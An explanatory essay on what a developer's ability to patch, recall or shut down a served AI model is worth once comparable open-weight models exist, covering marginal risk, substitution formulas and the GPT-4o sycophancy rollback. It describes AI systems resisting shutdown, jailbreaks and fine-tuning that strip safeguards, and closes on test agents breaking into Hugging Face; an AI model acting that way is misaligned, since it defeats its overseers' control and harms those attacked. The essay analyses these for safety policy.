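# What One AI Developer's Shutdown Capability Is Worth When Comparable Open Models Exist

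## What can a developer do to a model after release, and what does publishing the weights take away?

AI companies release their models in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own computers and let people use it over the internet, while others publish it so that anyone can download and run a copy. The choice matters most when something goes wrong after release, because a company can patch, restrict or switch off a model on its own computers but not copies on other people's. Those who favour keeping powerful models closed consider this control a safety advantage. People disagree about how large the advantage is once other companies have published models of similar ability.

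### Weights, and who holds them

A downloaded model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are made of many simple units joined by connections, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network gives useful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished weights can avoid that expense and needs only suitable hardware and standard software to run the model. They can also copy the weights like any other file.

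The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers. People use the model through an app, or their own software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

Many people call models with published weights "open source", which is usually wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source traditionally means that code, data and methods are all public, and that many developers of "open" models hold back the training data or part of the code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can run it and train it further, which is what matters for control. A licence does not do much to prevent this. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers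 allegedly used its models anyway.

Bengio and colleagues set out the degrees of access short of publication as a scale, which begins with models no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Midjourney's image model is available only through the company's own interface, while Anthropic sells API access to Claude. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights. All of these models count as closed. The change that matters for control comes at the next step, when the weights become available for download.

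### What a developer can do to a model it serves

The developer of a closed model runs the machines that handle every request to it, and most of the developer's powers after release follow from that. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists these powers in a framework modelled on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. A developer can block particular users or allow only approved ones. It can limit how many requests a customer sends per hour. It can filter dangerous outputs, reduce how much text the model can take into account, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, or cut its access to tools such as a web browser. It can also forbid risky applications and close the accounts of customers who break the rule.

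O'Brien and colleagues give an invented example of combining these measures. A company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users find that they can now build agents that work alone for long stretches. Journalists discover such agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company keeps the model in service throughout, but brings back the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again some months later, once it has identified the culprits.

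Real developers use the same tools. Anthropic, which makes Claude, required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so it could study and fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic also said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

When restrictions are not enough, the developer can replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The developer can also withdraw the model. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took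 down Galactica, which made things up, after three days.

A developer's shutdown capability is its practical power to stop all running copies of a model it has released, or to cut off particular users. A recall is the withdrawal or replacement of a released model because someone has found a fault or danger in it. The GPT-4o reversal was a recall in this sense. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow jailbreak. A developer can recall a closed model without anyone else's cooperation, whereas a carmaker needs owners to bring in their cars.

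The power still has limits. A shutdown can break every product that customers have built on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could cause deaths. Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw partly because nobody yet depended on them. The developer must also notice the problem, and a company that sees only the requests knows little about what customers do with the answers.

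A closed model's abilities can also spread beyond its developer's control through theft or distillation. A thief who takes the weights has everything a download would have provided, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Distillation means training one model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. If a rival distilled a closed model while it was in service, the developer cannot switch off the resulting student.

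### What ends when the weights are public

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists four things that closed developers can do and publishers of weights cannot: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses are found, control who has access, and withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says these options are "lost permanently" after an open release. The table shows how open release affects each control.

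| Control | Model served by its developer | Copies of published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can log and review requests | The developer cannot see what private copies do |
| Bans and vetting | The developer can close an account or refuse to open one | Anyone with a copy can use it and pass it on |
| Filters on requests and answers | They run on the developer's machines | Whoever runs the copy can switch them off |
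| Trained refusals | They hold unless a user finds a way round them | Further training can remove them |
| Patches and replacements | They reach all users | They reach only those who choose to install them |
| Suspension | It stops the model for everyone | It can slow new downloads, while existing copies keep running |

Trained refusals are the only safeguard here that stays with a downloaded model, since they are part of the weights, but they are weak protection. Users can undo refusals trained with current methods in minutes, using a few dozen training examples, according to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Customers have also used fine-tuning services to remove safeguards from closed, hosted models, but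 the altered versions stay on the developer's computers, and the developer can delete them.

Some people who release open models accept these limits too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. It accepts that a developer who publishes weights gives up the ability to gate access, monitor use or roll back the release, and it notes that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update, but it had no way to reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

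A company that publishes a model's weights may also sell access to the model through its own service, where it keeps every control in the table, but nobody has to use that service. AISI did not use either developer's service when it tested the hacking abilities of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 2026, so neither company could have stopped the tests by closing accounts. Running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, which keeps many people from setting up a copy themselves, but a capable team can still strip the safeguards and share the result with others.

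Some influence over a model remains after its weights are published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take it down, which deters casual users but not determined ones, and a developer can try to make a dangerous model obsolete by releasing a safer and better one. The developer can also act before publication, while it still has its controls. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely, and published it in full only after its safety evaluations. The most durable measure is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and later users have nothing to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and useful knowledge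 are closely intertwined, as they are in attacking and defending computer systems.

Users often want a model that its developer cannot change or withdraw. AISI counts this dependability among the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital or laboratory that has built its work on a downloaded model need not worry that the developer will retire it next month, but the developer also cannot take the model away from a criminal.

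On-premises deployment falls between serving a model and publishing it: a customer runs a vendor's closed model on hardware the customer owns or controls, and the weights stay private. The vendor knows who has the weights, can bind the customer by contract and can withhold later versions. Whether it can also see what the model is doing, or stop it, depends on the technical arrangements, and sometimes it can do neither. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in 2026 that it had no visibility into Claude's use and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed the model in classified settings. Anthropic had a motive to stress this, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk for allegedly interfering in how the military used its technology. The court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting that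 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). If Anthropic's description is right, stopping those copies would require the customer's consent, much as with a downloaded model, though here there is only one customer and Anthropic knows who it is.

### Shutdown capability is not corrigibility

Writers on AI safety also discuss whether an AI system would itself resist being shut down. They call a system corrigible if it does not resist correction, retraining or shutdown. The usual source is a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, which defines a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" (quoted in Critch and Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). The worry is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off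 or given a different goal, since either would leave its present goal unachieved. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels.

Corrigibility is thus a disposition of the model, while a shutdown capability is the developer's access to every running copy. Suppose a company trains a model that always stops when its operator tells it to, then publishes the weights, and a thousand people download them. Each person can stop their own copy by telling it to stop, but the company can't stop any of those copies. The model is still perfectly corrigible, but the developer has no shutdown capability because the "designated channels" now belong to whoever runs the copy.

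Suppose a model runs only in its developer's data centre and ignores an order to halt in the middle of a long task. It is not corrigible, but the engineers can still cut the power to the servers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, regards handling such cases as the whole purpose of a shutdown button, which has to work when every other assurance has failed. Cutting the power works only while all the copies are in the building. A system able to send its weights elsewhere could take the shutdown capability away, so a developer has good reason to want corrigibility as well. But making a model corrigible does not bring back copies that the developer has given out.

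### Marginal value

A developer with a complete shutdown capability may still prevent little harm by using it. Suppose a company discovers a gang using its model to write fraudulent messages and closes the gang's accounts. This prevents all the fraud that would have followed if the gang has no other tool as good, but only a day's worth if the gang downloads an open-weight model and resumes the next day.

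The marginal value of a shutdown capability is the harm it averts given what everyone else has already released. It is a counterpart to marginal risk, the risk a new release adds to what existing models and other tools already pose. Both depend on what other developers do, so the marginal value of one company's shutdown capability can fall even if the company and its model stay the same.

How much harm does one developer's shutdown capability still prevent when comparable open-weight models are already available? If not much, is that a good reason for the developer to publish its own weights, or to hold back less in other ways?

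## Why would open rivals make one developer's off switch worth little?

One argument that a single developer's off switch prevents very little harm comes from cybersecurity. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance led by the United States, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the warning as an admission that nobody can now keep powerful hacking tools from criminals, and agreed that nobody can. The debate in the title is over restricting Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

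Uren points to an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. The evaluation compared the model with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both released within the previous two months or so. It found Kimi competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren accepts this, and accepts that criminals cannot simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole hacking campaign. But experts work faster with one, and routine hacking no longer needs the best model. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". Uren therefore argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems, because one day everyone may have a model as good as Mythos on their desk.

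Uren also argues that a developer often can't tell whom to cut off. A security tester and a criminal may both ask a model to find a way into a company's network, and only their intentions differ. Closed developers would have this problem even if nobody had published a model's weights, so this argument is separate from the one about open rivals.

Uren was writing about guardrails and export bans, but the reasoning about open rivals applies equally to an off switch.

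### The argument step by step

1. A comparable model is freely available.
2. People who lose the closed model will switch to it.
3. Switching costs them little.
4. They then do about as much harm as before.
5. So switching off the closed model prevents little harm.

"Comparable" has to mean comparable at the harmful task. Kimi 2.5 might have fully replaced the developer's model for a hacker doing routine work, but not for one who needed to find new vulnerabilities. An average score across many tests can hide this difference.

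To count as "freely available", a model must be usable as well as free to download. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which defends open models, lists the requirements for building and deploying a Mythos-scale model. Someone has to train it and release the weights, and users need a harness (software that gives the model tools it can use) and enough computing power to run it.

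The substitute must also exist when the developer uses the switch. If it arrives six months later, the shutdown delays the harm by six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months and argues that this lead is valuable. If closed models were safe and open ones threatened to take over, people would have that time to prepare, with the closed models' help.

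The claim that people will switch is only about people who would do harm. If Anthropic suspends a model and a bank moves its customer service to another one, we learn nothing about whether criminals would switch. The argument holds only if most dangerous users know about the open model and are willing to set it up.

The same issue of Uren's newsletter has some evidence from ordinary cybercrime about how hard it is to switch tools. Operation Endgame, an international police operation, has been taking down criminal services since 2024. Many came back, including the Bumblebee malware after five months and SystemBC within three. In November 2025 police disrupted Rhadamanthys, a program that steals data from infected computers. Its customers could choose from newer programs, but the security company Proofpoint noted that they still had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks. Uren considers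 the takedowns worthwhile and compares them to mowing a lawn even though the grass grows back. Changing AI models may be easier than changing malware, however, since a hacker whose tools already accept several models may only need to change a setting.

The last premise, that the harm stays about the same, could be wrong in either direction. The open model may be less capable, so its users do less damage. But a criminal who switches to an unmonitored private copy may become harder to catch and do more damage.

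The premises also have to be nearly true all at once. Let H be the harm that people would have done with the closed model over the next year. Let *s* be the share of that harm due to people who switch, *t* the share of the year they have left once they are working again, and *q* the rate at which they do harm with the new model compared with the old one. The shutdown then prevents

H × (1 − *s* × *t* × *q*).

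Suppose, for illustration, that *s* and *t* are both 0.9 and *q* is 0.8. Their product is about 0.65, so the shutdown prevents about 35% of the harm, even though each figure seems to favour Uren. If the criminals become harder to catch and *q* rises to 1.25, the shutdown prevents nothing. The share *s* must measure harm rather than count people, since the most dangerous users may also be the most determined to find a replacement.

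### The marginal-risk framework

A closely related question is how much danger publishing a model's weights adds, which is called its marginal risk. A model's ability to give dangerous information isn't enough to answer this. An open language model may describe a pathogen accurately, but pages on the internet do too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a procedure from computer security to assess marginal risk in six steps. The table gives each step as written for open models, followed by a version for judging a shutdown capability.

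| Step | Judging a release of weights | Judging a shutdown capability |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | Who would misuse it, and would the developer notice? |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models? | How much would happen with this model off and open models still available? |
| Existing defences | What do filters, laws and police already stop? | What do they stop when the attacker uses an open model? |
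| Marginal risk | How much harm does the release add? | How much harm does the shutdown remove, after people switch? |
| Ease of defence | Can people build new defences against the added harm? | Can defenders make use of the time a shutdown gains? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the answer take for granted about attackers and technology? | How soon will better open models arrive, and what might the developer discover later? |

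Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with them. They found that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because non-experts could make these on a phone or laptop and good defences seemed hard to find.

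The cybersecurity judgement is more than two years old and rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By June 2026 Uren was describing open-weight models that helped experts find vulnerabilities faster. Estimates of marginal risk and of what a shutdown is worth need regular updating.

The general approach soon won wide support. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. It added that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, because a series of small increases could otherwise add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It calls marginal risk "one approach" and stresses how hard it is to estimate a model's effect on risk after release. Tse and colleagues still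 endorsed the approach in November 2026, writing that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, but they noted that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing ones. People who say that a new model or a shutdown "makes no difference" are therefore often relying on a comparison that nobody has made.

When the method is applied to a shutdown, the main comparison is with open models. For an open model, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, gives two comparisons, closed models and pre-existing technologies. Using both approaches can lead to a circular argument. One company publishes its weights because people can already use a rival's closed model, and the rival then says its off switch is useless because people can download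 the open one. Each may be right that its own decision changes little immediately, but after the open release nobody can withdraw the ability from everyone, which was still possible before. A fair account of an open release's marginal risk should therefore include how much it weakens other companies' off switches.

A release is also a single decision, while a developer keeps its shutdown capability for as long as it serves the model and may need it for reasons it can't foresee. OpenAI did not know when it updated GPT-4o that it would have to undo the update. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out unforeseen risks, and it covers only deliberate misuse, excluding scenarios in which an AI system takes over. These limits are reasonable for a study of misuse, but they exclude many of the reasons for a recall. An off switch may be valuable against a fault in the model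 itself even if it is nearly useless against hackers.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that those studies had not shown an added risk, which is weaker than concluding that there was none. Similarly, a lack of evidence that shutdowns help does not prove them useless. Anyone who calls an off switch worthless is claiming that people will move to other models and do as much harm as before, and needs evidence for that.

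### "If I don't, someone else will"

The argument from open rivals resembles a much older excuse, that someone else will do the harm if I don't. Philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa argued similarly. Glover observes that if this reasoning works, it excuses almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else will always be willing to do the job.

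The excuse is a problem mainly for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Kagan (2011) writes in *Do I Make a Difference?* that "consequentialism condemns my act only when my act makes a difference." Glover accepts that an act with no bad effects would not be wrong on this view. The main reply is that acts that seem to make no difference often do make one.

Sometimes the difference one supplier makes is real but too small to notice. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits then have moral doubts, so on the second raid each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for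 a hundredth of the harm. This does not apply where the result is all or nothing, as in an election that a candidate wins by a thousand votes. If one good open model gives attackers everything they need, a second supplier makes no difference, like an extra vote for the winner. If each new supplier makes attacks slightly cheaper or easier, each is responsible for a share of the harm, as the bandits are.

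Glover's other replies concern side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can do something more useful, and refusing on principle may make the work less respectable. Glover writes that such acts help create "a climate where social pressures are less". These effects can also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover admits that side effects will not always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers may influence nobody by refusing, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading AI company is more like Russell, because its rivals, customers and governments watch what it does.

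Another common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover does not think this question helps. The scientist can describe the act as "taking the job when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it", and if everyone did only that, the result would be no worse. AI developers could make the same argument about publishing models no better than those already available.

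The arms trade is a closer comparison, since its customers can also go to other suppliers. After Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said the police could have bought it from the United States. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (Christensen, 2020) argues that we should start by presuming that such a sale does make a difference. Buyers usually choose a supplier for a reason, such as better quality or a lower price. An extra seller may also push prices down, so that a regime can afford more weapons.

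If a criminal pays for a closed AI model when open ones are free, the closed model probably offers something the open ones don't, and the criminal would lose that in a shutdown. But the advantage might only be convenience, so the payment suggests that a shutdown would have some effect but doesn't show how large it would be.

Christensen's main reply is that arms sales also insult the victims by treating their interests as unimportant, whatever other sellers do. This argument seems stronger for tear gas sold to a known regime than for a chatbot sold to millions of strangers. *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* also draws a related distinction that is more useful here, between exporters who sell only if the sale is unlikely to make a difference and those who would sell anyway. A developer that cites open rivals when it publishes its weights should be able to say whether it would have published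 without them, because if it would have, the rivals were not its reason.

Another reply, from Kagan and several other philosophers, is that an act can be wrong because it might make a difference, even if it probably won't. Suppose an attacker would kill 5,000 people with a closed model, and there is one chance in ten that the open substitute would fail at a crucial step. Shutting off the closed model then saves 500 lives on average, even though it will most likely save none. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes that this reply works in general. The reply does need a chance large enough to matter, and a developer can get some idea of that chance by testing the open model on the same task.

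### What a developer changes and what it is responsible for

Some people would refuse to work on chemical weapons even if they were certain that refusing would change nothing. Glover connects this attitude with Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. On this view, who does the harm matters as well as how much harm there is.

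Glover thinks following this principle can amount to protecting one's own moral purity while others suffer for it. Bernard Williams imagined a traveller in South America who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if the traveller shoots one. Williams did not think it obvious that the traveller should accept. Glover thinks refusing would be wrong, though he says we can still admire someone who refuses out of reluctance to kill.

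Appealing to duties doesn't by itself let us set results aside either. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, discusses harms that many people cause together, and accepts that one person's act sometimes has no chance of changing the outcome. But Nefsky doubts that any theory, Kantian ones included, can explain why that person should act differently without showing that doing so would have a point.

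Whether a developer's decision changes the outcome is still a separate question from what the developer is responsible for. Uren is advising governments on how to reduce hacking, so it makes sense to ask only what each policy would change. But suppose a developer discovers a gang of fraudsters among its customers and leaves their account open because they would otherwise download an open model. The number of victims may be the same either way, but the developer is now knowingly helping the gang and taking its money. If it closes the account and the gang carries on with a downloaded model, the developer is no longer taking part in the fraud. Closing the account also doesn't harm honest customers, so Glover's complaint about clean hands has little force here.

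The complaint has more force when a developer suspends a model for everyone, because hospitals and businesses that depend on the model lose it too. If the attackers have all moved to an open model, the suspension prevents anyone from doing harm with the developer's own product but leaves the victims no safer.

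## For which kinds of harm does a substitute cancel the value of a shutdown?

A fraudster who loses one AI model will look for another, because they still want to commit fraud. But a model can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as giving dangerous medical advice or breaking into a computer it should have left alone. If the developer shuts that model down, nobody will look for a replacement with the same fault. A comparable open model therefore cancels much more of a shutdown's value when users intend the harm than when nobody asked for it.

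### Three invented cases

The earlier formula for criminals who change models also works for accidental harm. Let H be the harm that a model would do, or help people do, over the next year if it stayed in service, *s* the share of it that moves to a substitute, and *q* the harm from each use of the substitute relative to the original. Leaving out the time that switching takes, the shutdown averts

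H × (1 − *s* × *q*).

All the inputs in the table are invented.

| Reason for the shutdown | *s* | *q* | Harm that continues | Effect of the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, when the open substitute is somewhat less capable | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% | Averts 44% |
| A fault peculiar to one model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | Averts 91% |
| Misuse, when the open substitute has weaker safeguards | 0.9 | 1.2 | 108% | Raises harm by 8% |

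A shutdown can be worthwhile even if a large share of users switch to another model. When the model is faulty, more people switch than in the ordinary misuse case, but the shutdown prevents about twice as much harm because the model they switch to mostly lacks the fault.

A shutdown increases total harm when *q* is greater than 1/*s*. If 90% of the harmful use moves to the substitute (*s* = 0.9), this happens when the substitute is more than about 11% more harmful per use.

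Tests of Chinese open-weight models suggest that a substitute could cancel the value of a shutdown for some kinds of misuse. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the safeguards on Z.AI's GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards on the American models in the comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar test by SaferAI, a nonprofit. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

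*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done for Anthropic on Z.AI's successor to GLM-5.2. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the government's findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with these results.

But closed models are not always well protected. The Next Web also reports that Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A criminal who already had one of these jailbreaks would gain little freedom by switching to an open model.

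A substitute's price can also affect how much harm it does. UK AISI had models attack a simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, it estimated that one full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Since *q* measures harm per use, it leaves out the added harm from people using a cheap substitute more often.

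Strong safeguards on a closed model make H small, because few harmful requests succeed, and *q* large, because the same requests succeed more often on a substitute. So the developer with the best safeguards has the least to gain from switching off its model to stop misuse, and might do better to leave it running and watch for offenders. A shutdown can also hurt people who mean no harm. Someone in distress who loses a chatbot that suggests a crisis line may turn to one that doesn't.

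Nobody has good figures to put into the formula. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones. Tse and colleagues warn that a comparison made on release day cannot show how much harm a model will enable, partly because people may fine-tune it later.

### How long a shutdown helps

The figures for misuse are based on the assumption that criminals can switch at once. If the closed model is still ahead of every open one, criminals who need its extra ability have no substitute until an open model catches up. Suppose this happens six months after the closed model's release, and from then on *s* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.7. A shutdown on the day of release would avert all the harm for the first six months and 44% of it for the next six, or 72% over the year.

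Developers usually discover misuse later than that. If this developer acts four months after release, it has only two months of its lead left, and the shutdown prevents about 53% of the harm over the following year. If it acts six months or more after release, the shutdown prevents 44%. The six-month lag is invented too, though Barry measured a similar lag for hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

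Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows what a developer can do with such a lead. Anthropic kept the model from criminals without shutting it down, by at first giving it only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made similar abilities available to everyone.

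UK AISI calls this kind of interval "preparation time". If a software company repairs a flaw in May, an attacker who gets a capable open model in September cannot exploit that flaw, so a delay can prevent some attacks permanently. If nobody repairs the flaw, the delay only postpones the attack.

With a faulty model, the lag hardly matters. A rival model that catches up in ability six months later doesn't acquire the fault by doing so, though it might have the same fault if its developer distilled the faulty model or repeated the training mistake that caused it.

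### When any of several developers could cause a disaster

Some harms could come from several developers without any user switching between them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five companies are each building systems that might escape human control, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%. If one company has a perfect off switch and removes its own 2%, the total falls to 7.8%. The other four are as dangerous as before, but the switch has lowered the total by 1.8 points, close to the 2 points it would remove if that company were the only developer.

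Now suppose the other companies together already pose a 90% risk. The last company's 2% risk only makes a difference in the one case in ten where the others avoid disaster, so removing it lowers the total by just 0.2 points, from 90.2% to 90%.

Removing one developer's risk *p* lowers the total risk by *p* × (1 − *R*), where *R* is the combined risk from everyone else. *R* cancels most of the benefit only if the others are very likely to cause the disaster. Someone who calls one developer's off switch useless for this reason is assuming that the disaster will probably happen anyway. Even then, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points in the risk of a disaster that would kill a million people saves 2,000 lives on average.

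The calculation depends on the risks being independent, and they may not be. Developers copy one another's methods, so a mistake that makes one system dangerous may affect the others. If all five systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk would be 2%, and making one safe would not lower it.

It also assumes the disaster can happen only once, but many harms, such as break-ins at other companies, can happen repeatedly. A developer that removes its own 2% chance of causing a break-in lowers the expected number by 0.02, however many its rivals cause.

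Economists have studied similar situations with public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay for them. They usually assumed that people's contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. If each landowner along a river builds a stretch of flood wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, one success may be enough for everybody.

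Keeping a dangerous ability away from criminals is close to a weakest-link problem, because criminals can choose the model with the weakest controls among those good enough for the job. Suppose three such models have controls rated 9, 9 and 2 out of 10. If one developer improves its controls from 9 to 10, the public's protection stays at 2. Uren's argument that nobody can now keep hacking tools from criminals is a weakest-link argument.

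When a fault is peculiar to one model, each developer that withdraws its faulty product removes its own share of the harm, whatever its rivals do, so the contributions roughly add up. A disaster that any of five companies could cause falls somewhere between these cases. Each company's precautions reduce the risk, but they reduce it less when the others are careless.

Repairing software is closer to a best-shot problem, in which the single best effort determines the outcome. Once one developer's model has found a flaw and the software's owner has fixed it, the repair protects everyone who installs it, even from attackers using open models. So a developer can still use its model to protect people from hackers, even if shutting the model down would no longer do much to stop them.

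Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule greatly reduces people's tendency to contribute too little, while the best-shot rule increases it. Under the weakest-link rule, any one person can limit the total, so everyone's contribution matters. This helps little once a company has published a dangerous model, because nobody can then withdraw it to strengthen the weakest link. Developers can still act together on abilities that no open model has yet.

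### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI removed a fault from its own model by withdrawing an update to GPT-4o. The fault was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or too much agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

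OpenAI had made several changes to the model at once, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it.

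The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Open models of similar general ability already existed, such as DeepSeek's R1, but they did little to reduce the value of the rollback. Most of ChatGPT's users got the flattering model through an update, not by looking for one, and they lost it when OpenAI restored the old version, without having to move to another company's product. In terms of the formula, nearly everyone switched, but to an earlier OpenAI model with less of the fault. OpenAI published no measurement of how much less, so the 0.1 in the invented example is only a guess at *q* in a case like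 this.

Some people may have preferred the flattering version and looked for something like it elsewhere. Other developers that train on users' ratings could make the same mistake. But a rival's model would have cancelled the benefit of the rollback only if it had been about as sycophantic as the faulty update and had attracted most of the people the update was harming.

Publishing the update's own weights would have mattered far more than the availability of any rival's model. Because OpenAI had kept the weights private, it could remove the update for everyone about five days after the rollout began.

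### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had turned off some of their safeguards for the test. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

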